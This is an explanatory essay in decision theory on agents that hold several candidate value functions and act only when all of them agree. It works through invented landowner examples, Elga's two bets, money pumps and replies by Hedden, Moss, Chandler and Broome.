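# How an agent that acts only when its value functions agree can go wrong over a series of choices

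## Value functions, shared verdicts and choices made in sequence

In standard decision theory, an agent choosing among options has a single *value function*, which gives each outcome a number, higher for better, and it picks whatever gets the highest number. An agent that is unsure what it ought to value may instead keep a *value set*, a collection of candidate value functions, each based on a different account of what matters. A cautious agent of this kind acts on a comparison only when every function in the set gives the same result.

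Acting only when all the value functions agree looks safe, if timid, for a single choice, but its safety is less clear over a series of choices. Steps that each pass the test can add up to a course of action that none of the functions would have picked, or even one that every function ranks below some other course the agent could have taken. Philosophers have debated this problem mostly for uncertain beliefs rather than uncertain values. Elga (2010) makes a much-discussed argument in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* about a pair of bets that together guarantee a profit, but that a cautious agent may turn down one after the other.

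### Why keep several value functions

On a popular view in ethics, what is good for a person depends on what she would want under better conditions than her actual ones. Yudkowsky (2004) gives an example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. If Fred knew this, he would ask for box B, and it seems natural to say that he really wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this idea to all of humanity, proposing that a future superintelligent AI should act on what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

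The real Fred and the improved one differ by a single fact, so the boxes example has a clear answer, but larger questions may not. Yudkowsky calls it "spread" when the extrapolation has several probable results, and "muddle" when a person's wishes contradict each other. He proposed that the system act where the extrapolations converge, and that it require more agreement to do something than to prevent it. When the result is too chaotic, the system should not guess but leave the problem pending or shut down in a controlled way. This is a looser forerunner of acting only on agreement. Coherence in his sense comes in degrees, so a strong preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%, whereas under a rule of unanimity a single function can block anything. According to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, he considered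 the essay obsolete almost as soon as it was published.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that any one idealization has a special claim to authority. The same books and experiences, taken in a different order, might leave the same person with different final values. In another example, a novel that contains no falsehoods regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns it would do this to her. Her idealized self will have one value function if it reads the novel and another if it doesn't, and if it does, it will be glad to have read it. Carlsmith argues that full information would not settle the matter, because if the facts a person has now cannot determine what she should want for its own sake, the remaining facts cannot either. He still expects some agreement among his possible idealized selves. He thinks few of them would devote themselves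 to eating bricks, and that he might reasonably prefer the world any of them would make to the one he would make without further reflection. An agent that acts only when its value functions agree relies on this overlap.

This doesn't mean that anyone has to keep the whole set. Carlsmith treats idealized selves as candidate advisers, to whom the actual person may defer or not. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, goes further. He imagines Greenie, who wants health, good company and an interesting life, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. Her possible ideal selves include a conservationist and an eco-terrorist, who would appal each other although both grew out of the same desires. Horne argues that the actual Greenie may freely choose which ideal self to give authority. If she does, she has one value function again and avoids the difficulties described below. An agent still has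 a set of value functions if it has not made such a choice, or finds the choice too arbitrary to make.

### Shared verdicts

V is the value set, and v(A) is the number that a function v gives to option A. There is a *shared verdict* for A over B when v(A) > v(B) for every v in V. If A is a gamble, v(A) is its expected value, which is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

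Shared verdicts are transitive. If every function puts A above B and B above C, then every function puts A above C, because each function ranks options by the numbers it assigns them. Shared verdicts are also incomplete. If one function puts A above B and another puts B above A, there is no shared verdict on which is better. This differs from a tie, where a small improvement to A would make it better than B. Suppose A is worth 10 under one function and 0 under another, and B is worth 0 and 10. If A is improved to 11 and 1, both functions rank it above the old A, but the second still ranks B above both versions of A, so neither version beats B by a shared verdict.

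The definition has the advantage of needing no common scale. Each function compares A with B using only its own numbers, so multiplying all of one function's numbers by a thousand changes no verdict. The agent never has to decide whether a gain of 5 under one account of value is larger than a gain of 5 under another, as it would with any method that averages the functions. The drawback is that margins don't affect a shared verdict, so a function that scores B slightly above A blocks the move to A just as firmly as one that scores B far above A.

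### Three rules for a single choice

A landowner has a wet pasture. One account of her values, v₁, is mostly about human health, and the other, v₂, is mostly about wildlife. She can sell the land and give the money to a clinic, restore the wetland, or leave the pasture alone. The numbers below are invented, but their structure follows an example about gambles in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues.

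| Option | v₁ | v₂ | Default rule | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sell and fund a clinic | 10 | 0 | forbids | permits | permits |
| B: restore the wetland | 0 | 10 | forbids | permits | permits |
| C: leave the pasture alone | 4 | 4 | permits | permits | forbids |

The *default* is the option that results if the agent does nothing at the present choice. Here it is C. Under the *default rule*, she leaves the default only for an option that is better by a shared verdict. A is worse than C under v₂ and B is worse than C under v₁, so she stays with C.

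*Maximality* permits any option unless some available alternative is better by a shared verdict. There are no shared verdicts among A, B and C, so it permits all three. An agent can follow the default rule without violating maximality. If no option beats the default by a shared verdict, the default is maximal. If some option does, and the number of options is finite, then at least one of the options that beat the default is maximal, and choosing it satisfies both rules.

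*E-admissibility*, which Schervish and colleagues credit to the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an option only if at least one function in the set ranks it first or joint first. The function v₁ ranks A first and v₂ ranks B first. Neither ranks C first, so C is the only option E-admissibility forbids, yet it is the one the default rule has held the landowner to. Every E-admissible option is maximal, since no rival can be higher under all the functions if one of them ranks the option first. But a maximal option need not be E-admissible, as C shows. Maximality compares options in pairs, while E-admissibility depends on the whole menu. The landowner may choose C if she is offered only A and C, because v₂ then ranks it first, or only B and C, because v₁ does, but not if she is offered all three.

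Schervish and colleagues cite a theorem by the statistician Peter Walley for sets of probability functions. Under this theorem, the two rules coincide if the options include every lottery over the original options and the set of functions is closed and convex (roughly, it contains its own boundary and all the weighted averages of its members). Lotteries matter because a coin toss between A and B in the table has an expected value of 5 under both functions. C is worth only 4 under each, so there is a shared verdict for the coin toss over C, and C now fails maximality as well. The averages matter because neither v₁ nor v₂ ranks the coin toss first, but their equally weighted average ranks it joint first with A and B, at 5.

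### Trees and plans

A *decision tree* shows choices in the order the agent faces them. Each point of choice is a node, each option is a branch, and every path ends in an outcome. A *plan* specifies what to choose at every node the agent might reach.

Suppose the landowner can sell this year or wait. If she waits, next year she can restore the wetland, leave the pasture alone, or sell late to a buyer who pays less and drains the pond. This late sale, D, has a value of 9 under v₁ and −1 under v₂. The values of the other outcomes don't change.

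She could choose a whole plan at the start, applying her rule once to every plan in the tree. D then fails both maximality and E-admissibility, since selling at once (A) is better under both value functions. Or she could choose node by node, applying the rule each time to the options that remain. Next year A is no longer available. Among B, C and D, v₁ ranks D first, so E-admissibility permits D. Maximality permits it too, because no remaining option beats D under both functions. So if the rule permits her to wait this year because waiting keeps the restored wetland possible, she can wait and then sell late, even though both functions rank that outcome below an immediate sale.

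An agent with one value function does not make this mistake. If its function ranks A above D, and D above everything else available next year, then it ranks A above anything that waiting could bring, so the agent sells at once. The landowner goes wrong because she relies on v₂ when she waits and on v₁ when she sells.

Decision theorists distinguish several ways of making choices in a decision tree. A *naive* chooser picks a plan that looks acceptable now and takes its first step, without asking whether she will carry out the rest. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts her later choices and takes them into account now, so if she expects to make the late sale, she counts it as a result of waiting. A *resolute* chooser adopts a plan, say to wait and restore the wetland, and carries it out even if she would choose differently when deciding afresh.

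The tree contains two kinds of bad result. D is a *dominated plan*, meaning that every function in the value set ranks it below the same feasible alternative. C is an *unendorsed plan*, meaning that no function ranks it first, or joint first, among the feasible plans. The default rule leads to C here. If the landowner expects to leave the pasture alone next year, selling now does not beat leaving it alone under v₂, and next year neither restoring the wetland nor selling late beats leaving it alone under both functions. Every dominated plan is unendorsed, because a plan that is beaten under every function is first under none. But an unendorsed plan need not be dominated. Under v₁ she should have sold and under v₂ she should have restored the wetland, but no single alternative is better than C under both.

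A dominated plan is much more serious than an unendorsed one. Whichever account of her values is right, the landowner would have done better with the same alternative, so her uncertainty about values doesn't excuse the choice. An unendorsed plan might be a sensible compromise, depending largely on numbers that shared verdicts between A, B and C don't reflect. With C at 4 and 4, no weighted average of v₁ and v₂ ranks it first, and a coin toss would have been better under both. If C were worth 9 under each function, it would still be unendorsed by v₁ and v₂, but it would rank first under their equally weighted average and easily beat the coin toss, so it is hard to see what she would have to regret.

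### Sets of values and sets of probabilities

Almost all of this framework comes from work on uncertain belief. Elga describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second tube of toothpaste from a bag. The evidence seems too unspecific to support 54%, or any other exact figure, as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Many philosophers would represent a reasonable state of mind by a set of probability functions, with values ranging perhaps from 10% to 80%. More computing power would not help, because the evidence itself does not fix a number, much as full information may not fix a person's values. Elga himself rejects this view and concludes that perfectly rational agents have sharp probabilities, but Bradley and Steele (2014) dispute his conclusion in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*

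The belief and value cases are closely parallel in form. In the first, the worth of each outcome is fixed and the probability function varies, while in the second the probabilities are fixed and the value function varies. Either way, each option becomes a row of numbers, one for each function in the set, and the definitions of maximality and E-admissibility depend only on those rows. In the original example from Schervish and colleagues, one gamble pays 1 if a certain state obtains and 0 otherwise, a second pays the reverse, and a third pays 0.4 for sure. The probability of the state lies anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The sure 0.4 corresponds to the pasture, because at every probability in that range at least one of the other gambles has a higher expected payoff, but neither does across the whole range.

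Schervish and colleagues call an option favorable if it is the only admissible choice when the alternative is not betting, and they prove that no finite collection of favorable options can add up to a sure loss. If the total were negative in every state, its expected value would be negative under any probability function in the set. At least one of the options would then have a negative expected value under that function, so it could not have been favorable. By the same argument, if values add up across choices, an agent that leaves its default only when its value functions agree cannot accept options that add up to a sure loss. But this result covers only the options the agent accepts, whereas Elga's bets concern options it turns down.

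The parallel is weaker when values have to be compared across functions. The probability functions in these examples all apply to one scale of payoffs, and Elga explicitly assumes that each dollar is worth the same to the agent, so expected values can be meaningfully compared across functions. Γ-maximin, a rule that Schervish and colleagues discuss, picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. That option is the sure 0.4, because each gamble's expected value can be as low as 0.25. For the landowner, the same rule would compare a 4 under v₁ with a 0 under v₂, which is meaningless without a common scale.

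Evidence also affects a set of credence functions differently from a set of value functions. It is supposed to change credences, or degrees of belief. Someone who sees the next object come out of the bag, for example, no longer has a spread of probabilities about it. Elga therefore has to stipulate that his bets arrive in quick succession and that the agent learns nothing relevant, and changes no opinion, between them. Values need no such stipulation, or a much weaker one. The landowner can spend ten years learning about clinics and wetlands and revise every forecast she makes, and both value functions may still be in her set at the end. Her set can change, for instance if she finds out what longer reflection would lead her to want, or if she chooses, as Horne suggests, but nothing that happens to the land forces it to change. If her successive choices fit together badly, she will find it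 harder to explain this by a change in the evidence, as an agent with a set of credence functions often can.

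## Elga's two bets and their version for values

### The two bets

Elga begins with some proposition H, for example that it will rain tomorrow. An agent receives two offers, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false.

The agent knows from the start that she will be offered both bets, and she cares only about money. She may accept both, one, or neither. If she accepts both, she wins $15 on one and loses $10 on the other whatever the weather, so she ends up $5 ahead. If she refuses both, she gets nothing.

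An agent with a single probability for H never has reason to refuse both bets. If that probability is p, the expected value of bet A is 15(1 − p) − 10p, or 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6. The expected value of bet B is 15p − 10(1 − p), or 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. So she accepts only A if p is below 0.4, only B if p is above 0.6, and both if p is in between. She can judge each bet as it arrives without thinking about the other, because the two expected values always add up to 5 and so cannot both be negative.

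The agent's probability for H may instead be a range from 0.1 to 0.8. Mahtani (2016) works through this example in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. At 0.1, bet A is worth $12.50 and bet B is worth −$7.50. At 0.8, A is worth −$5 and B is worth $10. Under a rule that permits any choice supported by some probability in the range, she may refuse A because its value is negative at 0.8, and a moment later refuse B because its value is negative at 0.1. By refusing both, she passes up a guaranteed $5. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent would accept at least one of the bets.

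These bets cause trouble only if the range extends below 0.4 and above 0.6, but Elga notes that a suitable pair exists for any imprecise probability. Suppose the range is only 0.49 to 0.51 and each bet wins $50.50 or loses $49.50, so that accepting both guarantees $1. Bet A has an expected value of −$0.50 at 0.51, and so does bet B at 0.49, so the agent may again refuse both. In pairs like these, the guaranteed profit must be smaller than the width of the range multiplied by the gap between winning and losing. That product is $2 here (0.02 × $100) and $17.50 in the original example (0.7 × $25). An agent with a narrow range can therefore miss out only on profits that are small compared with the stakes.

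### Permissive and strict rules

Elga argues that anyone who thinks a perfectly rational agent can have imprecise probabilities must explain how such an agent should act. He wants a rule that forbids refusing both bets, leaves bet B optional when it is the only bet offered, and has some natural rationale.

E-admissibility and maximality fail the first of these tests, because they permit an agent to refuse both bets. Some defenders of permissive rules accept this. Elga quotes Levi, who saw no obligation to optimize under the same probability function in two different choices and thought that requiring this would make probability judgments too rigid over time. Elga also quotes Seidenfeld, who said he was sure that cowards may be rational. Seidenfeld was using a definition attributed to General George Marshall, in which a coward is someone who would bet neither on an event nor against it at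 odds of 1:2.

A stricter rule would tell the agent to use the midpoint of her range. The midpoint of 10% and 80% is 45%, which gives both bets a positive expected value, so she accepts both. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. The agent would have to value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, and if her evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is hard to see how it could support that price. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) adds that an agent who uses midpoints may not even bet like a rational agent with precise probabilities, a point he credits to the philosopher Sarah Moss. For values, taking a midpoint would mean giving the value functions fixed weights, which raises other problems.

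Other rules let the agent's response to bet A affect what she may do about bet B. Elga rejects these too, because refusing B has the same consequences for her whether or not anyone offered her A.

### The bets as choices about value

We can replace the two ends of the range with two value functions, v₁ and v₂. The expected values at 0.1 become the values under v₁, and those at 0.8 become the values under v₂. Suppose the landowner also owns a hay meadow. In offer A, a clinic wants to build on the dry end, which would be good for health but destroy some nesting ground. In offer B, a conservation trust wants to flood the wet end, which would help birds but also mosquitoes. She knows about both offers and has to answer the clinic first. These numbers are also illustrative.

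| Plan | v₁ (health) | v₂ (wildlife) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only A, the clinic | 12.5 | −5 | first under v₁ |
| Accept only B, the marsh | −7.5 | 10 | first under v₂ |
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | unendorsed, but not dominated |
| Accept neither | 0 | 0 | dominated: worse than accepting both under v₁ and v₂ |

As before, no single value function supports refusing both offers, because if v(A) and v(B) add up to more than zero, at least one of them is more than zero. With v₁ alone the landowner would accept the clinic and refuse the trust, and with v₂ alone she would do the reverse.

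With both functions in her set, maximality permits her to refuse A, because v₂ ranks refusing above accepting, and to refuse B, because v₁ does. It also permits her to accept either offer, so she could end up with any of the four plans. Under the default rule, she leaves the meadow as it is unless both functions favor a change, and they disagree about each offer taken alone. She must therefore refuse the clinic and then the trust, although both functions rank accepting both offers above refusing both. Elga objected to rules that permit an agent to do this, whereas the default rule requires it.

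She goes wrong because one dissenting function is enough to block each offer. She refuses A because of v₂ and B because of v₁, although accepting both would give her 5 under both functions. Relying on different functions for different choices is not itself the problem, since she would also have 5 if she accepted A because of v₁ and B because of v₂. If the two offers came as a single package, both functions would favour it and the default rule would let her accept. Anyone who wanted to keep the meadow unchanged would only have to make sure that she considered the offers separately.

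The result also depends on what counts as doing nothing. If each project goes ahead unless she objects, she lets both proceed, because her value functions don't agree on objecting to either, and she gets 5 under each function. The same default hurts her if the signs in the table are reversed. A is then worth −12.5 and 5, B is worth 7.5 and −10, and letting both proceed leaves her with −5 under each function. If doing nothing means refusing, she refuses both of these under the default rule, whereas maximality permits her to accept both. When refusing is the default, the default rule therefore does worse than maximality on offers that are good together, but better on offers that are bad together.

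Accepting both offers is itself an unendorsed plan, since v₁ ranks the clinic alone first and v₂ ranks the marsh alone first. With Elga's full range of probabilities, by contrast, accepting both bets is endorsed, because it ranks first on every probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The landowner has no value function between v₁ and v₂. She can still object to ending up with neither offer, because that plan is dominated.

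The landowner's refusals are slightly easier to defend than those of Elga's agent. Accepting both of Elga's bets yields $5 more than refusing both whether or not it rains, so it has the higher expected value under every possible probability function, including those the agent has ruled out. Accepting both of the landowner's offers is better than refusing both under every function in her set, and under any weighted average of them, but not under every possible account of value. An undisturbed meadow might matter for its own sake on an account she has never considered, and refusing both offers might then be best. But if she takes that possibility seriously, she should add the account to her set. Her value functions would then no longer all rank accepting both above refusing both, so refusing both would no longer be a dominated plan.

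### What the argument assumes

The argument's four main assumptions are that the agent knows both offers are coming, the values are additive, the set of value functions stays the same, and a rational agent must end up with at least one offer.

If the landowner doesn't know about the trust when she turns down the clinic, it is hard to blame her for the result, but she still ends up worse off under both functions than she might have been. An agent with only one of those functions would avoid this even if each offer came as a surprise, because it would accept whichever offer its function favors. So knowing about the trust in advance matters more for whether she is at fault than for whether the default rule leaves her worse off.

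It is safer to assume that sums of money add up than that other values do. Elga values every dollar equally only for convenience, and says that he could modify the examples to fit other scales. The two projects for the meadow might affect each other. The marsh might be bad for health by itself but good for it if patients at the clinic could walk there. If accepting both were worth 13.5 under v₁ instead of 5, the value functions would agree on adding the marsh once the landowner had accepted the clinic. Expecting this, she could accept the clinic too. Or mosquitoes next to a clinic might do so much harm that accepting both would be worse under v₁ than leaving the meadow alone. Refusing both would then not be dominated. If the values add up, neither can happen, because the marsh makes the same difference with or without the clinic.

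The version for values assumes that the value set stays the same, just as Elga rules out changes of opinion, including religious revelations and conversion experiences. A conversion seems unlikely to change anyone's opinion about rain, but it is an obvious way for values to change. If the landowner dropped v₂ from her set after refusing the clinic, she would refuse the trust as well and end up with neither. She could explain that she still cared about wildlife when the clinic asked.

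The remaining assumption is that a rational agent must accept at least one of the bets. Elga admits that he has "no additional arguments" for it. He asks readers to vividly imagine an agent who refuses both and to agree that she has fallen short of perfect rationality. Mahtani thinks this is enough, since refusing both bets would be stupid. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, considers it somewhat irresponsible to accept the assumption on intuition when the fate of imprecise probabilities depends on it.

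Chandler also shows that it doesn't follow from a more familiar principle, widely accepted by decision theorists, that a rational agent never chooses an option if another available option is better in every state. Accepting both bets is better than refusing both in every state, but the agent never has a choice between the two. She first accepts or refuses bet A, with B still to come either way, and by the time B is offered she has already dealt with A. Likewise, neither of the landowner's refusals, considered separately, goes against a shared verdict.

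People still use Elga's argument. In July 2026, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum cited his paper as a reason not to worry about an argument that relies on imprecise probabilities to conclude that altruists have no impartial justification for preferring any action to another.

### Hedden: separate selves

Sud (2014) writes that most replies, including those by Moss and the philosopher Brian Hedden, dispute the constraints Elga places on a good rule. Sud says that only a more direct defense would try to meet those constraints.

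Hedden argues in *Time-slice rationality* that, for the purposes of rational evaluation, the relation between one person's selves at two times is not importantly different from the relation between two people. In *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's book on the subject, Lenman quotes the book's two central claims. The first is that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time, and the second is that a person should treat her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times just as she treats her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

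Hedden (2013), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, applies this view to choices made in sequence. He takes a person's options at any moment to be the decisions she can make then. A series of actions over time isn't one of her options, so she cannot be irrational for performing it, although she may be irrational in one of the decisions that led to it. Hedden compares these cases to a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they both do worse than if they had cooperated. It doesn't follow that either of them was irrational.

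One of Hedden's examples concerns values directly. A traveler has no preference between a scuba trip to Australia and a safari in Botswana, and adding $50 to either wouldn't give her a preference. Each trip's ticket is in its own box. She first chooses which box gets an extra $50, and later chooses which box to take. She may put the money in with the scuba ticket and then take the safari ticket, even though she prefers the safari with $50 to the safari alone. Hedden notes that her preferences merely permit this, whereas in his other cases the agent's preferences favor each step towards the bad outcome. The landowner is like the traveler under maximality, but the default rule gives her no choice about either step.

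Hedden also points out that philosophers don't always blame the agent's attitudes when a series of choices turns out badly. In the Satan's Apple puzzle, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them one at a time. Anyone who eats infinitely many goes to Hell, but no single slice turns a finite number into an infinite one, so each slice seems worth eating. Few people conclude that it is irrational to want more apple. Elga could answer that this puzzle has no best plan, since for any finite number of slices it would be better to eat one more. His agent can easily avoid the bad outcome by accepting one of the bets.

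He could also say that the comparison with two people is weakest in the case he describes. The prisoners have different interests, whereas the agent has the same aims, the same opinion of H and the same relevant evidence when facing bet A as when facing bet B. *Against dynamic consistency* defends Hedden's view partly because a person has different evidence at different times, so no one viewpoint has authority over all the others. Elga's setup largely removes that difference. But DiGiovanni holds that even when the two selves share their values, the later one has no duty to make up for what the earlier one did, because she is deciding only what to do now. This fits the landowner's situation, since by the time the trust asks, the clinic is no longer available and v₁ ranks accepting the marsh below refusing it.

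Hedden does not excuse everyone who ends up with neither offer. On his view, the decisions a person can make depend partly on what she believes she would carry out. If the landowner is confident that she would stick to a decision to accept both offers, she can make that decision when the clinic asks. Both functions rank accepting both above refusing both, so even the default rule permits it. If she isn't confident, she needs some way to bind her later self. DiGiovanni argues that merely intending to accept the trust's offer would not oblige her to accept it, though defenders of resolute choice disagree.

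This view about blame carries over well from credences to values, but it is less useful as a defense of the default rule. Someone deciding whether to follow the rule, or to impose it on a trustee, mainly needs to know how things will turn out. The meadow turns out worse than it could have under both value functions, even if every decision along the way was blameless. Hedden himself allows that it can be rational to want to get rid of a harmful attitude that is not irrational in itself.

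### Moss: a change of mind

In *Credal Dilemmas*, Moss compares an agent with imprecise credences to someone in a moral dilemma. What she should do depends on both her range of credences and the precise credence she identifies with at the time, and she may change her mind about the latter. She might identify with a high probability of rain when she refuses bet A and a low one when she refuses bet B. Each refusal would then make sense from her point of view at the time.

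Elga stipulates that the agent's opinion of H doesn't change between the bets, so he could say that Moss has described a different agent. Moss might reply that the range stays the same and only the agent's identification with part of it has changed. But that reply doesn't defend an agent who refuses both bets without any change of mind, and Elga's premise applies to that agent too. If refusing both is reasonable only after a change of mind, a rule that always permits refusing both is still too permissive.

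A change of mind seems easier to accept for values than for credences. If Horne is right that Greenie may choose which of her ideal selves to give authority, there is no obvious reason she couldn't choose again later. The landowner might side with v₂ when the clinic asks and with v₁ when the trust asks. Refusing both offers would still be worse under both functions than accepting both, but she could explain each refusal by what she cared about most at the time.

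An agent that acts only when its value functions agree can't give this explanation, because it never sides with v₁ or v₂. The landowner refuses both the clinic and the trust because her functions disagree about each. Her functions and her rule are the same both times, so she can't say that she changed her mind.

### Chandler, Bradley and Steele: foresight

Chandler, like Bradley and Steele, argues that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. Mahtani places all three among critics who think Elga overlooked what an agent can do if she predicts her own later choices. These critics point out that an agent with imprecise probabilities need not refuse both bets if she follows Γ-maximin, judging each option by its lowest expected value.

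With a range of 0.1 to 0.8, the lowest expected value is −5 for bet A and −7.5 for bet B. An agent who follows Γ-maximin would refuse either bet if it were the only one on offer. When she knows that both are coming, she can reason backward from bet B. If she has accepted A, accepting B raises her lowest expected value from −5 to 5, so she will accept it. If she has refused A, accepting B lowers it from 0 to −7.5, so she will refuse. Her decision about A is therefore a choice between both bets and neither, and she accepts A. Elga concedes in his errata that Γ-maximin escapes his argument, but he points to other drawbacks. For example, it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid receiving relevant information.

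Γ-maximin would also lead the landowner to accept both offers. It usually requires the value functions to share a common scale, but here it only requires both to assign zero to the untouched meadow. No step compares two positive numbers or two negative ones, so multiplying all the v₂ numbers by a thousand would not change any of the choices.

Chandler proves that an agent who follows Γ-maximin will accept at least one of the bets, whatever her range, if some conditions are added to Elga's. She must know her own state of mind, and be certain that she will choose rationally later, that her opinion of H won't change, and that she will remember whether she accepted bet A. Chandler argues that Elga gives no reason to think an agent must accept one of the bets when these conditions don't hold. Elga could answer that a perfectly rational agent who knows the whole setup would meet most of them anyway,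 and he does say that she is sure her opinion won't change.

This dispute does not affect maximality or E-admissibility. Chandler shows that these rules permit the agent to refuse both bets even when all his conditions hold. They permit her to accept or refuse B whatever she did about A, so she cannot use them to predict her choice. Suppose the landowner thinks there is a 50% chance that she will accept the marsh, whatever she tells the clinic. Accepting the clinic then has an expected value of 8.75 under v₁ and 0 under v₂, while refusing it has an expected value of −3.75 under v₁ and 5 under v₂. Since v₂ still ranks refusing higher, she may refuse the clinic, and she may then refuse the trust too.

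Mahtani thinks Γ-maximin does better because it determines what the agent will do about bet B, but she doesn't think this saves imprecise probabilities. She argues that an agent with imprecise probabilities will bet unstably and so cannot rely on predictions of this kind.

The landowner's behavior under the default rule is perfectly predictable, but she still ends up with neither offer. If she accepts the clinic, doing nothing more leaves her with 12.5 under v₁ and −5 under v₂. Adding the marsh would change these values to 5 and 5, which is worse under v₁, so she would refuse the trust. If she refuses the clinic, she will also refuse the trust. She knows this when the clinic asks, so she is choosing between the clinic alone and the untouched meadow. Since v₂ ranks the clinic alone below the meadow, she refuses the clinic.

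Γ-maximin gives a different result because it allows a loss under one function to improve the worst figure. It would have her give up 7.5 under v₁ to raise v₂ from −5 to 5. The default rule never allows such an exchange. Once she accepts the clinic, the 12.5 under v₁ becomes part of her new default, and she may not give up any of it, even for a plan that both functions rank above the untouched meadow she started with.

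## What happens when the value functions disagree

The landowner ended up with neither offer for her meadow because, under the default rule, she refuses whenever her value functions disagree. Maximality lets her either accept or refuse in those cases, which exposes her to a different kind of loss.

### Two swaps that lose ground

Suppose she also owns a large building plot beside a village. A conservation trust offers to trade her a marsh for it. If she accepts, a farmer will then offer to trade her a building plot much like her first, but slightly smaller, for the marsh. She knows about both offers in advance. The numbers are again invented.

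| Holding | v₁ (health) | v₂ (wildlife) |
|---|---|---|
| A+: the large plot | 5 | 2 |
| A: the small plot | 4 | 1 |
| B: the marsh | 1 | 5 |

Maximality permits the first swap because v₂ ranks the marsh above the large plot, and the second because v₁ ranks the small plot above the marsh. If she makes both, she has exchanged A+ for A. Maximality would have forbidden that exchange if made directly, because both functions rank A below A+. E-admissibility also permits both swaps, because each is a choice between two options and each option ranks first under one of the functions.

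A *money pump* is a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson calls this one the Single-Souring Money Pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A souring of an option is a version of it that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and the same in all others.

Maximality sets no limit on the loss. The second swap is permitted as long as v₁ ranks the new plot above the marsh, however low v₂ ranks it. If the farmer offered a contaminated plot worth 1.1 under v₁ and −100 under v₂, she would still be free to take it, and two permitted swaps would have moved her from 5 to 1.1 under v₁ and from 2 to −100 under v₂. With Elga's bets, by contrast, the stakes and the width of the agent's range limit the profit she can miss.

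### From small improvements to money pumps

The plots and the marsh have the same structure as a standard example in the debate over whether values are always comparable. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* quotes it from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judges that neither tastes better. She also judges that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee, so the first two drinks are not tied. The philosopher Joseph Raz called a similar resistance to small changes the "mark of incommensurability".

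The example becomes a money pump if we give her the more fragrant tea, let her swap it for the coffee, and then let her swap the coffee for the ordinary tea. Gustafsson credits this pump to Chang (1997). In *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice*, Peterson (2007) used a money pump to argue against the idea that two things can be "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equally good. His central premise is that value guides choice, so an agent may not choose the less valuable of two things but may choose either if they are equal or on a par. From this and a few other premises, he concludes that she can lose out to an exploiter.

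Gustafsson objects that Peterson implicitly assumes a myopic agent, one who judges each trade as if it were her only choice. Looking ahead protects the landowner only a little. Let q be the probability she assigns to making the second swap after the first. Giving up the large plot is then worth 5 − 4q under v₂, while keeping it is worth 2, so the first swap is better under v₂ whenever q is below 0.75. Above 0.75, keeping the plot is better under both functions, and maximality forbids the swap. She may therefore accept the marsh because she thinks she will probably keep it, and then swap it anyway.

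### Permitted losses and forced losses

Maximality never requires the landowner to lose anything. She may keep the large plot, or take the marsh and stop there. Gustafsson calls a pump *forcing* if rationality requires the agent to take every step of it, and this one is not. He also thinks it is a poor way to exploit someone, because if the agent keeps the marsh, the exploiter has only traded one thing for another.

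He is cautious even about calling the swaps permitted. When an agent prefers neither of two options and is not indifferent between them, he holds that choosing either is neither rationally permitted nor prohibited. His argument requires only that neither choice is irrational.

Her ability to avoid the loss matters a great deal for judging whether her preferences are irrational, but less for choosing a rule for her to follow. If she tosses a fair coin whenever her functions disagree, she will make both swaps one time in four. Over ten separate pairs of offers like these, she has about a 94% chance of making both swaps in at least one pair.

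### Which swap was the mistake

If she makes both swaps, it is hard to say where she went wrong. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, the philosopher Broome discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France who must choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French in Britain. In Broome's version, the student turns down a reasonably safe passage on the first day and accepts a more dangerous one on the second. Neither passage is definitely better or worse than staying, but he ends up with the more dangerous one when he could have had the safer one.

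Broome once thought that the student does nothing wrong, and that the student's intention to stay would normally keep him from leaving the next day. Broome now treats such cases as cases of vagueness. "Better" has many possible precise meanings, or *sharpenings*, and a claim is definitely true if it is true on all of them. On every sharpening, either the safe passage is better than staying or staying is better than the dangerous passage. So the student definitely made a wrong choice, although there may be no answer to which choice was wrong.

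The same reasoning applies to the landowner, with her value functions in place of the sharpenings. Under v₁ her mistake was giving up the large plot, and under v₂ it was giving up the marsh. Knowing this does not help her much in deciding whether to accept the farmer's offer. Broome denies that the student's first choice settles what he ought to do on the second day, and once the landowner has the marsh, her functions disagree about the offer just as they would if she had always owned it.

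*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* defends the more lenient view that someone can lose out in this way without being any less rational. Suppose there is also an improved marsh, B+, worth 2 and 6. One owner has given up A+ for B, another has given up B+ for A, and both now have to choose between A and B. To avoid ending up with something worse than she gave up, the first must choose B and the second must choose A. But if only the options still available matter, B can't be the more rational choice for one owner and A for the other. The paper argues that letting past options decide would amount to the sunk cost fallacy. Some choice rules take rejected options into account and so avoid the paper's conclusion.

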